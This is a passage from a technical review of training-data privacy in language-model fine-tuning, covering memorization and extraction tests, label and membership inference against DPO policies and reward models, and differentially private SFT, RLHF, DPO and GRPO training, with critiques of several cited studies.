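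A high embedding score can mean that the model has copied a record, or only that it has learned what such records look like. Barbero and colleagues give examples of both. The bank loan question reproduced the details of a training example. In another case, with a score of 0.97, the model wrote a task about rounding a list of numbers to powers of two. The closest training example had nearly the same instructions, but the two lists had no numbers in common.

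Both kinds of match are useful to someone who wants to copy a dataset, but only the first kind matters for privacy. Suppose a model trained on the lithium conversation writes, "I take sertraline for depression and I have just found out I am pregnant. What are my options?" This might score above 0.95 against the woman's question, but it would describe a different person, who may not exist.

Texts that ask different questions can also score high. In one pair that scored 0.85, one text asked for the number of days between two dates and the other for the time a professor would spend marking. Barbero and colleagues report an average best match of 0.892 with the chat markers and 0.857 with only the marker that begins any text. So the difference between an ordinary match and apparent memorization is only about a tenth of the scale.

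Testers can check for leakage by comparing the model's output with records it never trained on, but not every such comparison is suitable. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a common score for synthetic data, which is the share of training records that are closer to some synthetic record than to any held-out record. Testers take a share well above 50% as a sign of leakage.

A simulation in *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) suggests how a distance-based test can report copying that didn't happen. The simulated model never saw the training data and produced only fairly typical points. Typical points are close to most others, so the model's output was closer to the training data than real held-out points were, and the test reported copying with near certainty. The error disappeared when the test took into account that the output was just as close to the held-out points as to the training data.

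A better test compares the model's output with both the training records and a set of held-out records. A developer could randomly exclude half of the users from training, generate a million texts with the trained model, and count how many closely match a record from each half. If 3,000 texts match a record from the training half and 2,800 match one from the held-out half, most of the matches come from what the conversations have in common, and only the difference of 200 suggests copying. The developer should remove near-duplicates first, because a held-out record may otherwise have a close copy in the training data.

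Similarity measures can also miss real leaks. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that distance measures for synthetic tables failed to flag records containing a value that identified one person, because the rest of the record was different. Text has the same problem. If a model writes a recipe that ends with the woman's phone number, the rest of the recipe will not resemble her conversation about lithium.

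Embedding similarity is good for finding candidates, but it doesn't establish a privacy breach by itself. An auditor still has to check whether the output contains details specific to the matching record, and whether the model could have produced them without training on it. For names and numbers, an exact search is better than edit distance or embeddings, since one wrong digit makes a phone number useless but barely changes either measure.

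### Why the two studies don't conflict

Pappu and colleagues found very little extraction after reinforcement learning, while Barbero and colleagues describe models as readily repeating data from both SFT and reinforcement learning. Most of the difference comes from what they counted. Pappu and colleagues chose particular records and measured how many the model would complete. Barbero and colleagues collected the model's output and measured how much of it resembled any record. Because they compared each generated text against 939,000 records, it had many more chances to match one. They also used a looser definition of a match and had no control model.

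The two studies agree that models can reproduce a substantial amount of their SFT training text. For reinforcement learning, the questions reproduced word for word are consistent with a low rate of memorization. Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set had 142,770 examples, so a model that memorized 0.5% of them would have memorized about 700 questions. An attacker who generates 100,000 texts could find some of those, even though the risk to any one question is small. But a rate of 0.5% could expose thousands of people if a developer has a million users.

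### Extracting SFT records

Training repeatedly on the same records quickly makes them easier to extract. An early experiment, summarized in SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-7B on 1,000 texts. The attacker knew the first 50 tokens of a text, generated 20 continuations, and picked the one whose loss had fallen most relative to the original model. This recovered the next 50 tokens exactly for about a seventh of the texts after two training passes, half after three, and nine-tenths after four. Some texts were exposed even to an attacker who knew only the first two tokens.

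Repetition within the dataset has a similar effect. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted email addresses and phone numbers into a training set of about 83,000 examples and fine-tuned models on it for three passes. In one experiment with Gemma-2-2B, they used the same 50 addresses and numbers at every level of repetition. The model revealed none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, and 90% when each appeared ten times.

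The number of copies needed for extraction varied between models. With ten copies, the extraction rate was 64% for LLaMA-3.2-1B but close to zero for Gemma-3-1B, which reached 62% at 50 copies. Signing every message with a phone number could therefore put a user at risk even if no single conversation would. Developers should remove or protect all copies of the number together.

The examples above come from text that the models were trained to write. In many pipelines, the user's question is only context. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, looked for names that appeared only in this kind of input. On synthetic financial documents, almost all of the apparent leakage was present before fine-tuning. The model correctly completed 3,402 names before fine-tuning and 3,601 after, while the number of different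 names fell slightly, from 1,758 to 1,720.

On German hospital records, the same attack recovered about one name both before and after fine-tuning. When the attacker also knew the first letter of the name, the average number of correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 46 after, but the number of different names recovered was similar, at about 15 before and 14 after. Using names only as input seems to have limited the harm in these experiments.

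It doesn't rule out leakage, though. Barbero and colleagues report that OLMo 2 repeated some questions word for word even though training had covered only the answers. They suggest an explanation. A small training step of size $\eta$ on answer $A$ to question $Q$ changes the log-probability of the question by approximately

$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log P(A|Q)\big)^{\top}\big(\nabla_\theta \log P(Q)\big).$$

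This is positive if the weight change that makes the answer more likely also makes the question more likely. That is plausible when the answer repeats the question's words, as a medical answer about lithium and pregnancy would. Barbero and colleagues offer this as speculation and did not measure the two gradients.

Developers can also use DPO to make a model less likely to reveal names. Szep and colleagues built preference pairs in which the rejected response contained real names and the chosen response masked them. On the hospital records, this reduced the number of times Llama 3.1 8B wrote any name in the dataset from 5,469 to 18. The effect was much weaker on a model with one billion parameters. The method also trains the model on the names again, because the rejected responses contain them. Even if the model no longer writes the names, its log-ratios could still reveal that they were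 in the training data, so an auditor should also run a membership test on those pairs.

Membership tests can't replace extraction tests. Noor and colleagues checked whether membership scores could predict which of the inserted addresses and numbers a model would reveal. Across eight sets of training runs without added noise, the window-counting attack of Chen and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.54, and the loss had 0.69. An auditor who tried to extract only the records with the highest membership scores would therefore miss many that the model can reproduce.

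## Testing whether people's choices can be recovered from policies and reward models

In many preference datasets, the text is public and only the choice is secret. Suppose someone has the lithium question and both answers, perhaps because the woman posted a screenshot, and wants to know which answer she clicked. They can easily check which answer a trained model favours and guess that she chose it. Even if the guess is correct, it is harder to tell whether her record affected which answer the model favours.

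### Why high accuracy proves little

If one answer is polite and the other is an insult, anyone can guess which one a person chose, so a model can predict the choice without having been trained on that pair.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, used trained models to predict the labels of their own training data. A model trained to recognize handwritten digits from labels protected at ε = 0.1, a very strong guarantee, predicted 96.2% of its training labels correctly. It was also right about 97.0% of new images, so its accuracy on the training images isn't evidence of a leak.

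They also prove that label privacy can't cap the accuracy of such attacks, however small ε is. If the text makes the label certain, an attacker can guess it without the model. What label privacy does limit is the attacker's advantage, meaning the attack's accuracy minus that of the best possible guess from the text alone. With δ = 0,

$$\text{advantage}\;\le\;1-\frac{2}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

This limit allows a gain of up to 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1. For a choice between two answers, the gain is at most half that. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts from even odds can be right at most 73% of the time, a gain of 23 points. An attacker who is already 80% sure that the woman chose B gains no accuracy. The odds on A start at 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 2.72, the most that ε = 1 allows, leaves them below even, so the attacker guesses B whatever they learn from the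 model. Their confidence in B can still change to anywhere between 60% and 92%.

The proof assumes that each label is independent of the other records, but one person's choices are usually related. If a model reveals how an annotator answered ten political questions, those answers help predict the eleventh, and the limit for a single label no longer holds.

### Memorization advantage

In *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how much better an attacker infers the true labels with access to privatized labels than with the public features alone. For preference data, it is hard to know how well an attacker could do with the public features alone. Jiang and colleagues estimate this from pairs that the model didn't train on.

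Their attacker computes the log-ratio of each response as in DPO, but against the pretrained model, from before any SFT, instead of the reference model. The attacker guesses that the person chose the response with the higher log-ratio. Let $A(\pi,S)$ be the share of correct guesses on a set of pairs $S$. The memorization advantage is

$$\text{MemAdv}=\big[A(\pi_\theta,\text{train})-A(\pi_{\text{prior}},\text{train})\big]-\big[A(\pi_\theta,\text{test})-A(\pi_{\text{prior}},\text{test})\big].$$

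The prior model $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ was not trained on the preference labels. Jiang and colleagues use the pretrained model again, and the guess is the response to which it assigns higher probability.

Take the earlier lithium example, with the pretrained model as the starting point. The prior model slightly favours Answer A, which is wrong. Training raised the log-probability of Answer B by 3 and lowered that of Answer A by 5, so the attack on the policy correctly guesses B. That looks like a leak, but a policy trained on other people's choices might have moved the same way. Only the totals over many pairs can help separate the two explanations. In this invented example, the result is a memorization advantage of 7 points:

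| | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses from the aligned policy | 74% | 66% |
| Correct guesses from the prior model | 55% | 54% |
| Gain | 19 points | 12 points |

The 12 points on test pairs reflect what the policy learned about people in general. Subtracting the prior model's accuracy corrects for training pairs that happened to be slightly easier to guess.

Jiang and colleagues measured this advantage, in percentage points, on three datasets. Humans labeled HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summaries, while an AI judge labeled UltraFeedback. Their own method, PrivDPO, randomizes the size and direction of each pair's training step.

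| Training method | ε | HH-RLHF | TL;DR | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none | 9.76 | 7.36 | 9.58 |
| DPO after randomized response | 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| PrivDPO | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| DPO after randomized response | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Two other private methods scored between 0.06 and 0.85. Ordinary DPO leaked information about people's choices after a single pass over the data, letting the attacker guess seven to ten more choices correctly per hundred training pairs than general learning would explain.

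DPO may not be responsible for all of the leakage. In the main comparison, ordinary DPO started from ordinary SFT, which trains only on the chosen responses. The private methods started from a version of SFT that trains equally on both responses and so can't reveal which one was chosen. Because the attack compares the final policy with the pretrained model, it also picks up anything the model memorized during SFT. An auditor can separate the two stages by computing the attack's advantage for the SFT model and again for the final policy.

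The small differences between the private methods mean very little because Jiang and colleagues mostly used one random seed, and in preliminary runs the accuracy on test pairs varied by around one percentage point between seeds. Scores near zero also don't verify the privacy guarantee. Jiang and colleagues present the attack as a sanity check, not as the worst case. It ignores the intermediate checkpoints that an attacker could see under their threat model and uses no shadow models.

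Like AUROC, memorization advantage is an average, so it can be low even when an attacker can infer the choices of a few people with unusual tastes almost with certainty. An auditor should therefore also select the 1% of training pairs and the 1% of test pairs where the model favours one response most strongly, and compare its accuracy on the two sets.

### Making the baseline a coin toss

A developer can avoid estimating the baseline by choosing some labels at random. For example, before training, the developer could toss a coin for each of 1,000 pairs to decide which response to label "chosen". Knowing people's preferences doesn't help an attacker guess these labels, so guessing would get about 500 right. An attacker who gets 600 right must have learned some information about them from the model. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes an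 earlier audit that worked this way. The random labels can make the model worse, and they can't be added after training. The model may also memorize nonsensical labels more readily than ordinary ones, in which case the audit would overstate the risk to real people.

Kalemaj and colleagues, at Meta, designed a test that doesn't change the training data. After training, the auditor tosses a coin for each record to decide whether the attacker sees it with its real label or with one drawn at random from the predictions of a reference model trained on other data. The attacker has to guess whether the label is real, and should be right half the time without access to the trained model.

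Their attacker scores a label by comparing the probability $p$ that the trained model gives it with the reference model's probability $q$:

$$s=(p-q)(1-q)^2.$$

Suppose the trained model gives a 75% chance that the woman chose B, and the reference model gives 40%. If the auditor shows the label B, the score is $0.35\times0.6^2=0.126$, and the attacker guesses that the label is real. If the auditor shows A, the score is $-0.35\times0.4^2=-0.056$, and the attacker guesses that the label is made up. The squared factor gives more weight to labels to which the reference model gives a low probability. The attacker may skip records with scores near zero.

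An auditor can convert the share of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε and compare it with a developer's claim. For image classifiers, the bound was 2.1 to 2.5 without label privacy, 1.9 to 2.2 at a claimed ε of 10, and 0.4 to 0.9 at a claimed ε of 1. The audit could therefore detect strong protection but could barely distinguish weak protection from none. If a developer claims ε = 8 and the audit gives a bound of 2, the claim may be true or the developer may have added no protection. A bound well above the claimed ε would be strong evidence of a mistake, as long as the reference model is good.

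That condition matters for preference data. If the reference model sometimes labels an insult as preferred to a polite answer, the attacker can spot the made-up label without consulting the trained model, and the audit will report a leak that isn't there. The best available reference is probably a reward model trained on comparable pairs from other people. Kalemaj and colleagues tested the method on images, advertising clicks and text classification, so its power on preference pairs is still unknown.

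### Reward models

Inferring a label from a policy requires four log-probabilities, two of them from an earlier model. With a reward model, the attacker scores both answers and subtracts one score from the other. If B gets 4.1 and A gets 3.0, the predicted probability that a person prefers B is $\sigma(1.1)$, or 75%. Training pushed the predicted probability of each recorded choice towards 100%, so anyone who can query a reward model can try to infer the label of any pair they hold.

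As with a policy, a correct guess alone proves little, so an attacker needs to compare the reward model with a similar one that didn't train on the woman's data. If that second model scores B 0.4 points below A, it gives B only a 40% chance. The rise from 40% to 75% is then some evidence that she chose B, though the attacker would need several such comparison models to know how much the figure varies by chance.

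Pappu and colleagues compared reward models that had and hadn't trained on a set of 1,489 positive and 1,503 negative examples of programs. The two models that had trained on the set gave the positives high scores and the negatives low scores, with a clear gap between the groups. A third, which had not trained on it, gave both groups very similar scores. Someone with access to either of the first two models could have inferred most of the labels from its scores.

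But this doesn't show that the reward models memorized individual labels. Every positive example contained an invented file path that looked private, and every negative example kept its original path, so a reward model could have learned the single rule that private-looking paths are good. It would then separate new programs just as well as the training programs, and its memorization advantage would be zero. Scoring held-out programs with the same kinds of path would have shown which explanation is right. Pappu and colleagues wanted only to confirm that the reward models had fitted their data before looking for that data in the policy.

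They suggest that organizations may be able to use sensitive records for reward modelling because the policy reproduced so little of this data. That is reasonable if the developer keeps the reward model private and worries mainly about the policy repeating text, but not if the developer publishes the reward model or needs to keep annotators' choices secret.

Apparently no one has published a membership or label attack aimed directly at a reward model; Feng and colleagues attacked policies. The nearest measurement is the 7 to 10 points for DPO, since a DPO policy and its reference model together work as a reward model trained with the same kind of loss. A separate reward model could leak more or less, depending on its size and how many times it trains on each pair. Until someone measures that leakage, a developer who wants to release a reward model should treat the labels as exposed or run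 the tests above first.

### Reward models that learn individual tastes

Some reward models store a vector, a short list of numbers, learned from each annotator's choices. The model uses this vector to adjust its scores, so the same answer can get different scores for different annotators.

Memorization advantage would badly understate the privacy risk of a personalized reward model. Suppose such a model predicts 85% of one woman's choices about abortion, both on pairs it trained on and on new ones, while a model trained without her data predicts 60%. The memorization advantage could be zero, because the personalized model does equally well on old and new pairs. But the extra 25 percentage points came from her data and let an attacker predict her answers to questions she was never asked. A personalized model should therefore be compared with one trained without that person's data, and the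 privacy unit should be everything the person contributed.

The vectors could also reveal facts about annotators that no single choice reveals. Recommender systems store similar vectors for their users, and *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites studies in which those vectors leaked private attributes. It also cites a study that inferred people's gender from their ratings after only a small set of users had disclosed their own gender. The paper's own attack trains a classifier on the vectors of known items, then uses it to identify other items from their vectors. Someone who knew the politics of 200 annotators could similarly train a classifier on their reward model vectors and use it to infer the politics of the other annotators. No published test of this on reward models seems to exist either. A developer can remove the most direct route by deleting the vectors before release, though the shared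 weights will still have been trained on everyone's choices.

### Opinions and proportions of a group

A group can also have secrets that aren't about any one member. Suppose a union trains a model on its members' reactions to possible pay offers, and the employer obtains the model. If 700 of 1,000 members would accept an offer, removing one person's answer changes that share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Differential privacy for each member hides that small change but doesn't hide that about 70% of members would accept.

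In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) tested for this kind of leak using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics and social norms. They fine-tuned a language model on the averaged answers of different regions. An attacker with the model's weights then tried to tell which region a given record came from. The paper describes the attacker's chance of success as high and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

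This is weak evidence about ordinary preference training. The model was trained on averaged answers to pick a rating on a survey scale, and its training included no preference pairs. The training was also meant to reproduce a region's opinions, so it isn't surprising that the result was recognizable. The experiment does show that averaging people's answers protects individuals but not the group. Qi and colleagues then protect the averaged labels with mechanisms such as randomized response, but they leave attacks on individual respondents to future work.

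An attacker may instead want to know what share of the training records have some property, such as the share of a clinic's patients who are women. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) studied this for SFT data in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*. They fine-tuned an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. In one attack, the attacker asks the model to write many such conversations and counts the women in them. In the other, the attacker trains shadow models on data with known shares and measures how often each produces words such as "his" and "her".

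When training covered the whole conversation, the two attacks missed the true share by 3.5 and 3.3 percentage points on average, while always guessing 50% would miss by about 13. When training covered only the doctor's answers, the first attack missed by 18 points, worse than guessing, and the second by 10. Leaving the user's words out of the loss therefore helps to hide who the users were. In a second dataset, about medical calculations, the attacks estimated the share of records that used one particular formula. They missed by about 1 point, compared with 1.3 for always guessing 5%, except that the counting attack missed by 21 when training covered only the answers.

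Huang and colleagues then used preference training as a defence. They had the fine-tuned model write conversations, and if too many featured women, they marked those featuring men as preferred. DPO on these pairs pushed the model's output towards an even split, with almost no loss in the quality of its medical answers. The counting attack's error rose from 3.5 to 17 points, but the word-frequency attack's error rose only from 3.3 to 7, which was still far better than guessing.

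Ordinary preference training has no such target and may leave the proportions unchanged. Even the training designed to hide them did so only partly. On prompts that the defence had not trained on, the counting attack's estimates were off by 12 points, slightly better than guessing. The frequency of "her" in the outputs for those prompts still closely tracked the true share of women across the nine models, with a correlation of 0.90 after DPO, compared with 0.92 before. An attacker who knew about the defence could also apply it to the shadow models and learn which words still reveal the share.

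## Training with whole records kept private

To guarantee privacy for the entire lithium conversation, including the question, both answers and the click, a developer has to limit how much training can depend on any of it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out the standard method, DP-SGD, which clips each record's effect on the model and adds noise to hide what remains. Much less noise is enough if only the click is private, as the next section explains.

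### One private update

A gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small change in that weight would raise the loss. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and moves the weights the opposite way. An unusual record can have a very long gradient and dominate the update. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

1. Put each record in the batch at random, with probability $q$.
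2. Compute each record's gradient separately, and shrink any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and pass the result to the optimizer.

Take a model with two weights, a limit of $C=1$ and a batch of three records:

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
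|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium conversation | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Recipe | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Travel question | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0, 0.6) |

Without clipping, the sum would be (3.3, 4.2), almost all of it from the lithium conversation. The clipped sum is (0.9, 1.0). Leaving out the woman's record would make it (0.3, 0.2), a change of length 1, the most any record can cause.

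Let $\sigma=1$ and suppose the noise is (−0.7, 0.5). The noisy sum is then (0.2, 1.5). Dividing by three gives (0.07, 0.5), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights move by (−0.007, −0.05). An attacker who sees (0.2, 1.5) and knows the other two records can't tell whether hers was there, because noise of (−0.1, 1.3) would have produced the same sum without it. That sum is only 1.6 times as likely with her record as without it.

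The noise almost completely obscures the gradients from a batch of three. In a larger batch, the noise stays the same size while whatever the gradients have in common adds up. Wu and colleagues therefore used batches of 4,096 pairs to train a private reward model, compared with 64 for an ordinary one.

Choosing $C$ is a compromise, because a low limit distorts the gradients and a high one requires more noise. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) found in experiments at ε = 1 that doubling or quadrupling $C$ made policies from private DPO and private RLHF substantially worse.

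### Adding up the privacy cost

Every update uses up some of the privacy budget. The total used depends on $q$, $\sigma$, the number of updates and $\delta$, but not on $C$, since the noise grows in proportion to $C$. Random sampling greatly reduces the total because the woman's record is missing from most batches, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

The reported ε also depends on how it is calculated. With $q=1\%$, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* uses a method called the moments accountant and gets ε = 1.26 after 100 passes over the data. An older general theorem gives 9.34 for the same training. The moments accountant gives a tighter bound because it tracks the privacy loss of the particular kind of noise used.

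Checking a claimed ε therefore requires the four numbers, to repeat the calculation, and knowledge of how the software chose its batches. If it shuffled the data once and went through it in order, a calculation that assumes fresh random sampling doesn't apply. The claimed ε may also leave out trial runs. Zhao and colleagues point out that their privacy budget covers the final run but not the runs they used to choose its settings, and that this is common practice in private fine-tuning.

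### Why pairs and large models make it expensive

DP-SGD needs each record's gradient separately, whereas ordinary training adds gradients together as it computes them. For a model with three billion parameters, one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes 12 GB, so a simple implementation with a batch of 64 would need 768 GB for gradients alone. Software for training large models also splits each gradient across many GPUs, which makes it hard to clip. When Jiang and colleagues ran DP-SGD on a model of this size, it used over 80 GB on every GPU and took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

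*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) introduced ghost clipping to avoid the memory problem. A first backward pass computes the length of each record's gradient without storing it. The software then multiplies each record's loss by $\min(1, C/\text{length})$, and a second backward pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly.

This trick works less well on long texts because the memory it needs can grow with the square of the text's length, as *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) explains. According to *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022), the trick saves memory in a layer only if twice the square of the number of tokens is less than the number of weights in the layer. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the limit is about 2,900 tokens.

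DPO makes this harder because each record contains two responses. The gradient for one pair is

$$g=-\beta\,\psi\,\nabla_\theta\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big],$$

where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss and $\psi$ is the probability that the current policy implies for the wrong choice. In the earlier lithium example, $\psi$ fell from 0.5 to 0.31 during training. The developer has to process both answers and clip the difference as one gradient. If the software treats the answers as separate records and clips each to $C$, the pair can change the sum by $2C$, and noise sized for $C$ gives a weaker guarantee than the developer claims. Ghost clipping also has to handle both texts together, so two texts of 1,000 tokens need as much memory as one of 2,000.

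Jiang and colleagues found that DPO barely learned anything when trained with DP-SGD. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HH-RLHF at ε = 16, a very weak privacy guarantee. The model ranked 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% after ordinary DPO. Its loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO reached 0.62. Varying the clipping limit from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference. They conclude that off-the-shelf DP-SGD is unsuitable for aligning language models.

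This experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it kept the batch size of 64 from ordinary DPO and added noise to the whole model. With $\sigma=0.37$ and three billion coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about $20{,}000\,C$. The 64 clipped gradients can add up to at most $64\,C$, so the noise was over 300 times as long as the largest possible signal. In Zhao and colleagues' successful private reinforcement learning, the ratio was eight or nine. Much of the difference comes from LoRA, which trains only small adapters, so noise is added to far fewer coordinates. Jiang and colleagues show that DP-SGD fails when a developer adds it to an ordinary DPO recipe, but a recipe designed for privacy might do much better.

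### The first private RLHF pipeline

Wu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, were the first to apply differential privacy to all of RLHF. They used DP-SGD with LoRA for SFT, the reward model and PPO, each on a separate set of private data. The total privacy loss stays within one stage's budget only if each person's data is in just one set.

The reward model needs private training even though PPO adds noise, because that noise protects the PPO prompts and is only large enough to hide a change in one prompt's gradient. If the developer trained the reward model without privacy on data that included the lithium pair, removing that pair would slightly change the reward model and therefore the score of every answer in every batch. In a minibatch of 256 prompts, the size used for private PPO, each clipped gradient could change by up to $2C$ and the sum by up to $512\,C$,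 which noise sized for a change of $C$ wouldn't hide.

If the reward model is trained without differential privacy, randomly sampling PPO batches wouldn't protect a preference pair, because the pair would affect every batch through the reward model. Training the reward model with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) solves this problem. PPO can then use the model's scores freely, because further computation on a differentially private output doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as it doesn't use the preference data again.

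Wu and colleagues also changed PPO to make only one pass over each batch of answers. Ordinarily, the policy writes a batch and PPO makes several passes over it, four by default in the TRL library. If the woman's prompt is in the batch, it affects the updates in all four passes. The usual privacy accounting assumes a new random selection each time, so it would understate the privacy loss. Using a single pass didn't seem to hurt performance. With the smallest GPT-2 model at ε = 4, the average reward was 2.74 with one pass, 2.73 with four and 2.64 with eight.

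### Results on film reviews and summaries

The first task was to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. A public sentiment classifier supplied the rewards, so this experiment used no human preferences and no private reward model. GPT-2 Large started with an average reward of −0.24 and reached 3.20 at ε = 4, close to the 3.32 it reached without privacy. At ε = 1 it reached only 0.71, less than either of the smaller models. Wu and colleagues had tuned the settings at ε = 4, which may explain the low reward at ε = 1.

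The second task, summarizing Reddit posts, used all three stages and 179,000 human preference records. Privacy cost more here. These are the average rewards:

| Model | Private SFT, ε = 1 | After private PPO, ε = 1 | Private SFT, ε = 4 | After private PPO, ε = 4 | After PPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.76 |
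| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 1.49 |

At ε = 1, private PPO made all three models worse than they had been after SFT. At ε = 4 it improved them, but they still performed well below the models trained without privacy.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap, because Wu and colleagues scored every policy with the reward model they had trained without privacy. PPO had trained the non-private policies to score well on that same model, while the private policies had learned from a different one. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries, GPT-2 Large scored only slightly lower at ε = 4 (13.88) than without privacy (14.64). Limited computing power also held the private models back by restricting them to one pass over the prompts in the PPO stage, compared with 100 on the film reviews.

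Small differences between scores at different privacy budgets mean little, since GPT-2 Large did better at ε = 2 (1.14) than at ε = 4 (1.06) or ε = 8 (0.93), even though a larger budget means less noise. The results show that private RLHF can work on small models from 2019, but they are a poor guide to how it would affect a current one. The guarantee also has a weakness because $\delta$ was one divided by the number of records. As explained earlier, a procedure could meet this guarantee and still expose one record on average.

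### When one person appears at every stage

The assumption that each person's data is in only one set doesn't suit a chatbot that learns from its users, because one conversation can be used in all three stages. The developer then has to divide a total privacy budget among the stages.

In the summary results, private PPO made the models worse when ε was 1 at each stage. Even then, someone in all three sets would have a total ε of 3 by simple addition. More exact accounting would bring the total somewhat below 3 but would not improve the models. A developer could avoid the problem by assigning each user to one stage at random, but each stage would then have less data.

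*PrivMedChat* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses the same collection of medical conversations for the SFT data, the preference pairs and the PPO prompts. In each pair, a physician's answer is preferred to a non-expert's. The pipeline uses DP-SGD at every stage, including for the critic, an extra model that PPO uses to predict rewards. Each component has its own privacy budget, so a patient's protection depends on the combined total. An auditor should ask for that total instead of accepting the figure for one stage.

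### Private DPO and PPO with better optimizers

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, reported much better results at moderate privacy budgets. They argued that earlier work had used the wrong optimizer. Plain SGD multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate. Adam also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and takes smaller steps where that average is large. Privacy noise inflates the average, so their method, DP-AdamW, subtracts the amount the noise is expected to add. It also applies weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at each step. None of this weakens the privacy guarantee, because the optimizer uses only gradients that already contain noise.

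They tested DPO and PPO on GPT-2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, with budgets from 0 to 10 and without privacy. A public reward model scored the answers to 300 prompts. For the Llama model, the average scores were:

| Method | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with DP-AdamW | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
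| PPO with DP-AdamW | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| DPO with DP-SGD | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.65 |

Taken at face value, the results show that privacy does not reduce performance at ε = 3 or above, and that DP-AdamW clearly outperforms DP-SGD. Chen, Tang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 15% over existing methods.

However, the DP-SGD results are labeled with a citation of Wu and colleagues, who used AdamW for private SFT and for the private reward model, so the comparison isn't really with existing methods. The baseline is plain SGD, apparently at the same learning rate as Adam, although SGD usually needs a much higher one. AdamW's advantage is also slightly larger without privacy (0.23) than at ε = 3 (0.20), so it has little to do with how well the optimizer handles privacy noise.

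The privacy guarantee is also doubtful. The printed algorithm clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient. *DataGuard* (2026) notes that one record can then change the result by $2C$. Enough noise can still make the training private, but the noise needed no longer shrinks as the batch grows. Under the paper's formula, ε = 3 over three passes requires $\sigma\approx7$, so the noise added to each weight would be about seven times as large as the length of the entire clipped gradient. A model seems unlikely to learn as well with that much noise as with none.

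The experiments may have used less noise than that. The methods section explains that the moments accountant doesn't directly apply to the paper's method of sampling batches, but the experiments section reports using it. Without the actual value of $\sigma$, nobody can check the claimed privacy budgets.

A more basic problem is that the gaps between methods in the DeepSeek results are too regular. DPO beats PPO by either 0.0250 or 0.0254 in all 24 comparisons, across three optimizers and eight budgets. DPO with DP-Adam beats DPO with DP-SGD by exactly 0.0500 at the three smallest budgets and exactly 0.1100 at the other five. Separately trained models should not differ by such constant amounts, especially when training adds random noise. Until someone explains these figures or reproduces the experiments, they are not a sound basis for choosing a budget or deciding between DPO and PPO.

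### Clipping all the responses to one prompt together

Group-based reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO generate several responses to each prompt, so one prompt contributes several gradients. Private PPO avoided this by generating one response per prompt. If GRPO generates eight responses to a confidential bug report and the developer clips each response's gradient to $C$, removing the report removes eight gradients, which can change the sum by up to $8C$. Noise sized for $C$ protects only a single response, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for each response would weaken to ε = 8 for the prompt.

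GRPO also compares each reward with the group's average, so changing one reward changes the advantages of all eight responses. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine the losses of all responses to a prompt into one gradient, clip it once and add noise once. Each prompt can then change the summed gradient by at most $C$, however many responses the policy generates.

This works only if the software compares rewards within each prompt's group. Some implementations also rescale rewards or advantages across the whole batch, so one prompt could alter the gradients of all the others and the privacy guarantee would fail.

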